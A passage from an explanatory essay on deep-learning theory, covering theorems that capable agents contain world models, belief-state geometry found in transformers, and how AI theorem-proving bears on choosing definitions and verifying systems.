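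Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent concerned only with the next step need not contain such a model. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The model's average error was smaller when the agents could handle longer goals, much as the formula suggests.

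*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose at random or can't see the whole state. For random choices, the proof needs δ to be below one half, since an agent that tosses a coin between two options already achieves half the best possible success, and its choice reveals nothing. The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals concern the true states, and the agent may achieve them without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concerned only what the agent can observe, it could achieve them perfectly without knowing the underlying world.

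Savage's theorem also derives beliefs from choices, but those beliefs need not be true, and an observer can attribute beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues recover facts about the actual environment because they assume competence instead of consistency. However, they have to know the agent's goals in advance, so their theorem doesn't help to discover an AI's goals. It also doesn't establish that the agent uses its model to plan.

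### A shape predicted in advance

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) found support for a theory of prediction in real neural networks. The theory comes from computational mechanics, a branch of mathematics for working out what an ideal predictor has to keep track of.

Consider a source that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who arrives partway through and sees a 1 can't be sure which step printed it. The second step always prints 1 and the random step does so half the time, so the odds are two to one in favour of the second step. If another 1 follows, the observer knows that the first came from the second step, because a 0 always follows the random digit. In general, the observer's belief *b*, a list of probabilities for the source's hidden states, changes after symbol *x* to

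*b*′ = *b*T⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of *b*T⁽ˣ⁾).

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of printing *x* while moving from one hidden state to another.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For one source that Shai and colleagues used, the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. They trained a small transformer to predict the source's next symbol and recorded the 64 numbers it computed at each position. A flat slice through this 64-dimensional space contained the predicted fractal, which had formed gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the procedure used to find the slice had not created the fractal.

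The network also represented more than it needed to predict the next symbol. In another source, some of the 36 possible beliefs lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions further ahead. The distances between beliefs explained 95% of the variation in the distances between the network's representations, while the distances between next-symbol predictions explained only 31%. The theory had predicted a complicated shape before anyone looked for it, a kind of success that the comma-free code lacked.

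The sources in these experiments were tiny and artificial, so later researchers tried richer ones. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the theory to sources made of separate parts, and *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) applies it to interacting agents. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for the same geometry in language models trained on ordinary text. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026), a hidden variable with eight states arranged in a ring influenced the wording of otherwise natural documents. A network trained on these documents tracked a noisier version of the ideal observer's beliefs.

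*Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) points out that the theory describes what a perfect predictor of the training source would represent, but does not predict how a network will handle sequences that its training left out. Pachocki's complaint that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalization therefore still holds.

### What changes when AI can prove theorems

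As AI systems prove more theorems, finding proofs becomes a smaller part of building a theory, but someone still has to decide what is worth proving.

Simon and colleagues considered the objection that AI would understand itself before people did. They thought it unlikely that AI working alone would suddenly solve the theory of deep learning, and expected human experts to stay involved. AI may well need less help with problems that are stated exactly, but several open problems on their list have no exact statement yet. These include how to define a "feature" of a network, which notion of simplicity training favours, and in what sense two representations are similar.

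A clear specification makes it possible to verify software. People needed about 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4, and AI systems that write proofs could greatly reduce the labor such work requires. Programmers agree on what a memory error is, and the code determines whether one can occur. There is no comparable definition of an AI that does what people would want. Even if there were, the work on compact proofs suggests that any proof that a trained network meets it might be too long to find.

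Choosing definitions is hard because a small change can reverse a result. The world-model theorem holds for goals about the true state of the world but fails for goals about what the agent observes. Whether representations count as converging as a whole depends on whether the measure includes distances. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that researchers use the term "world model" for several different things, from learned simulators to models that generate video. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a definition, but not that the definition fits the systems people are worried about. A faster prover would have proved Turner's power-seeking theorems sooner, but they would still have been about optimal policies instead of trained networks.

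Proving theorems quickly still helps with this work, because researchers can find out sooner what a proposed definition implies and drop it if the consequences are absurd. Independent discovery and experimental evidence can also suggest that a definition is a good one. *Beliefs in feedback* notes that researchers in reinforcement learning and computational mechanics arrived separately at the same idea of a belief state, and Shai and colleagues then found that state inside neural networks. AI systems that can run experiments as well as prove theorems could test other proposed definitions, such as that of a goal, in the same way.
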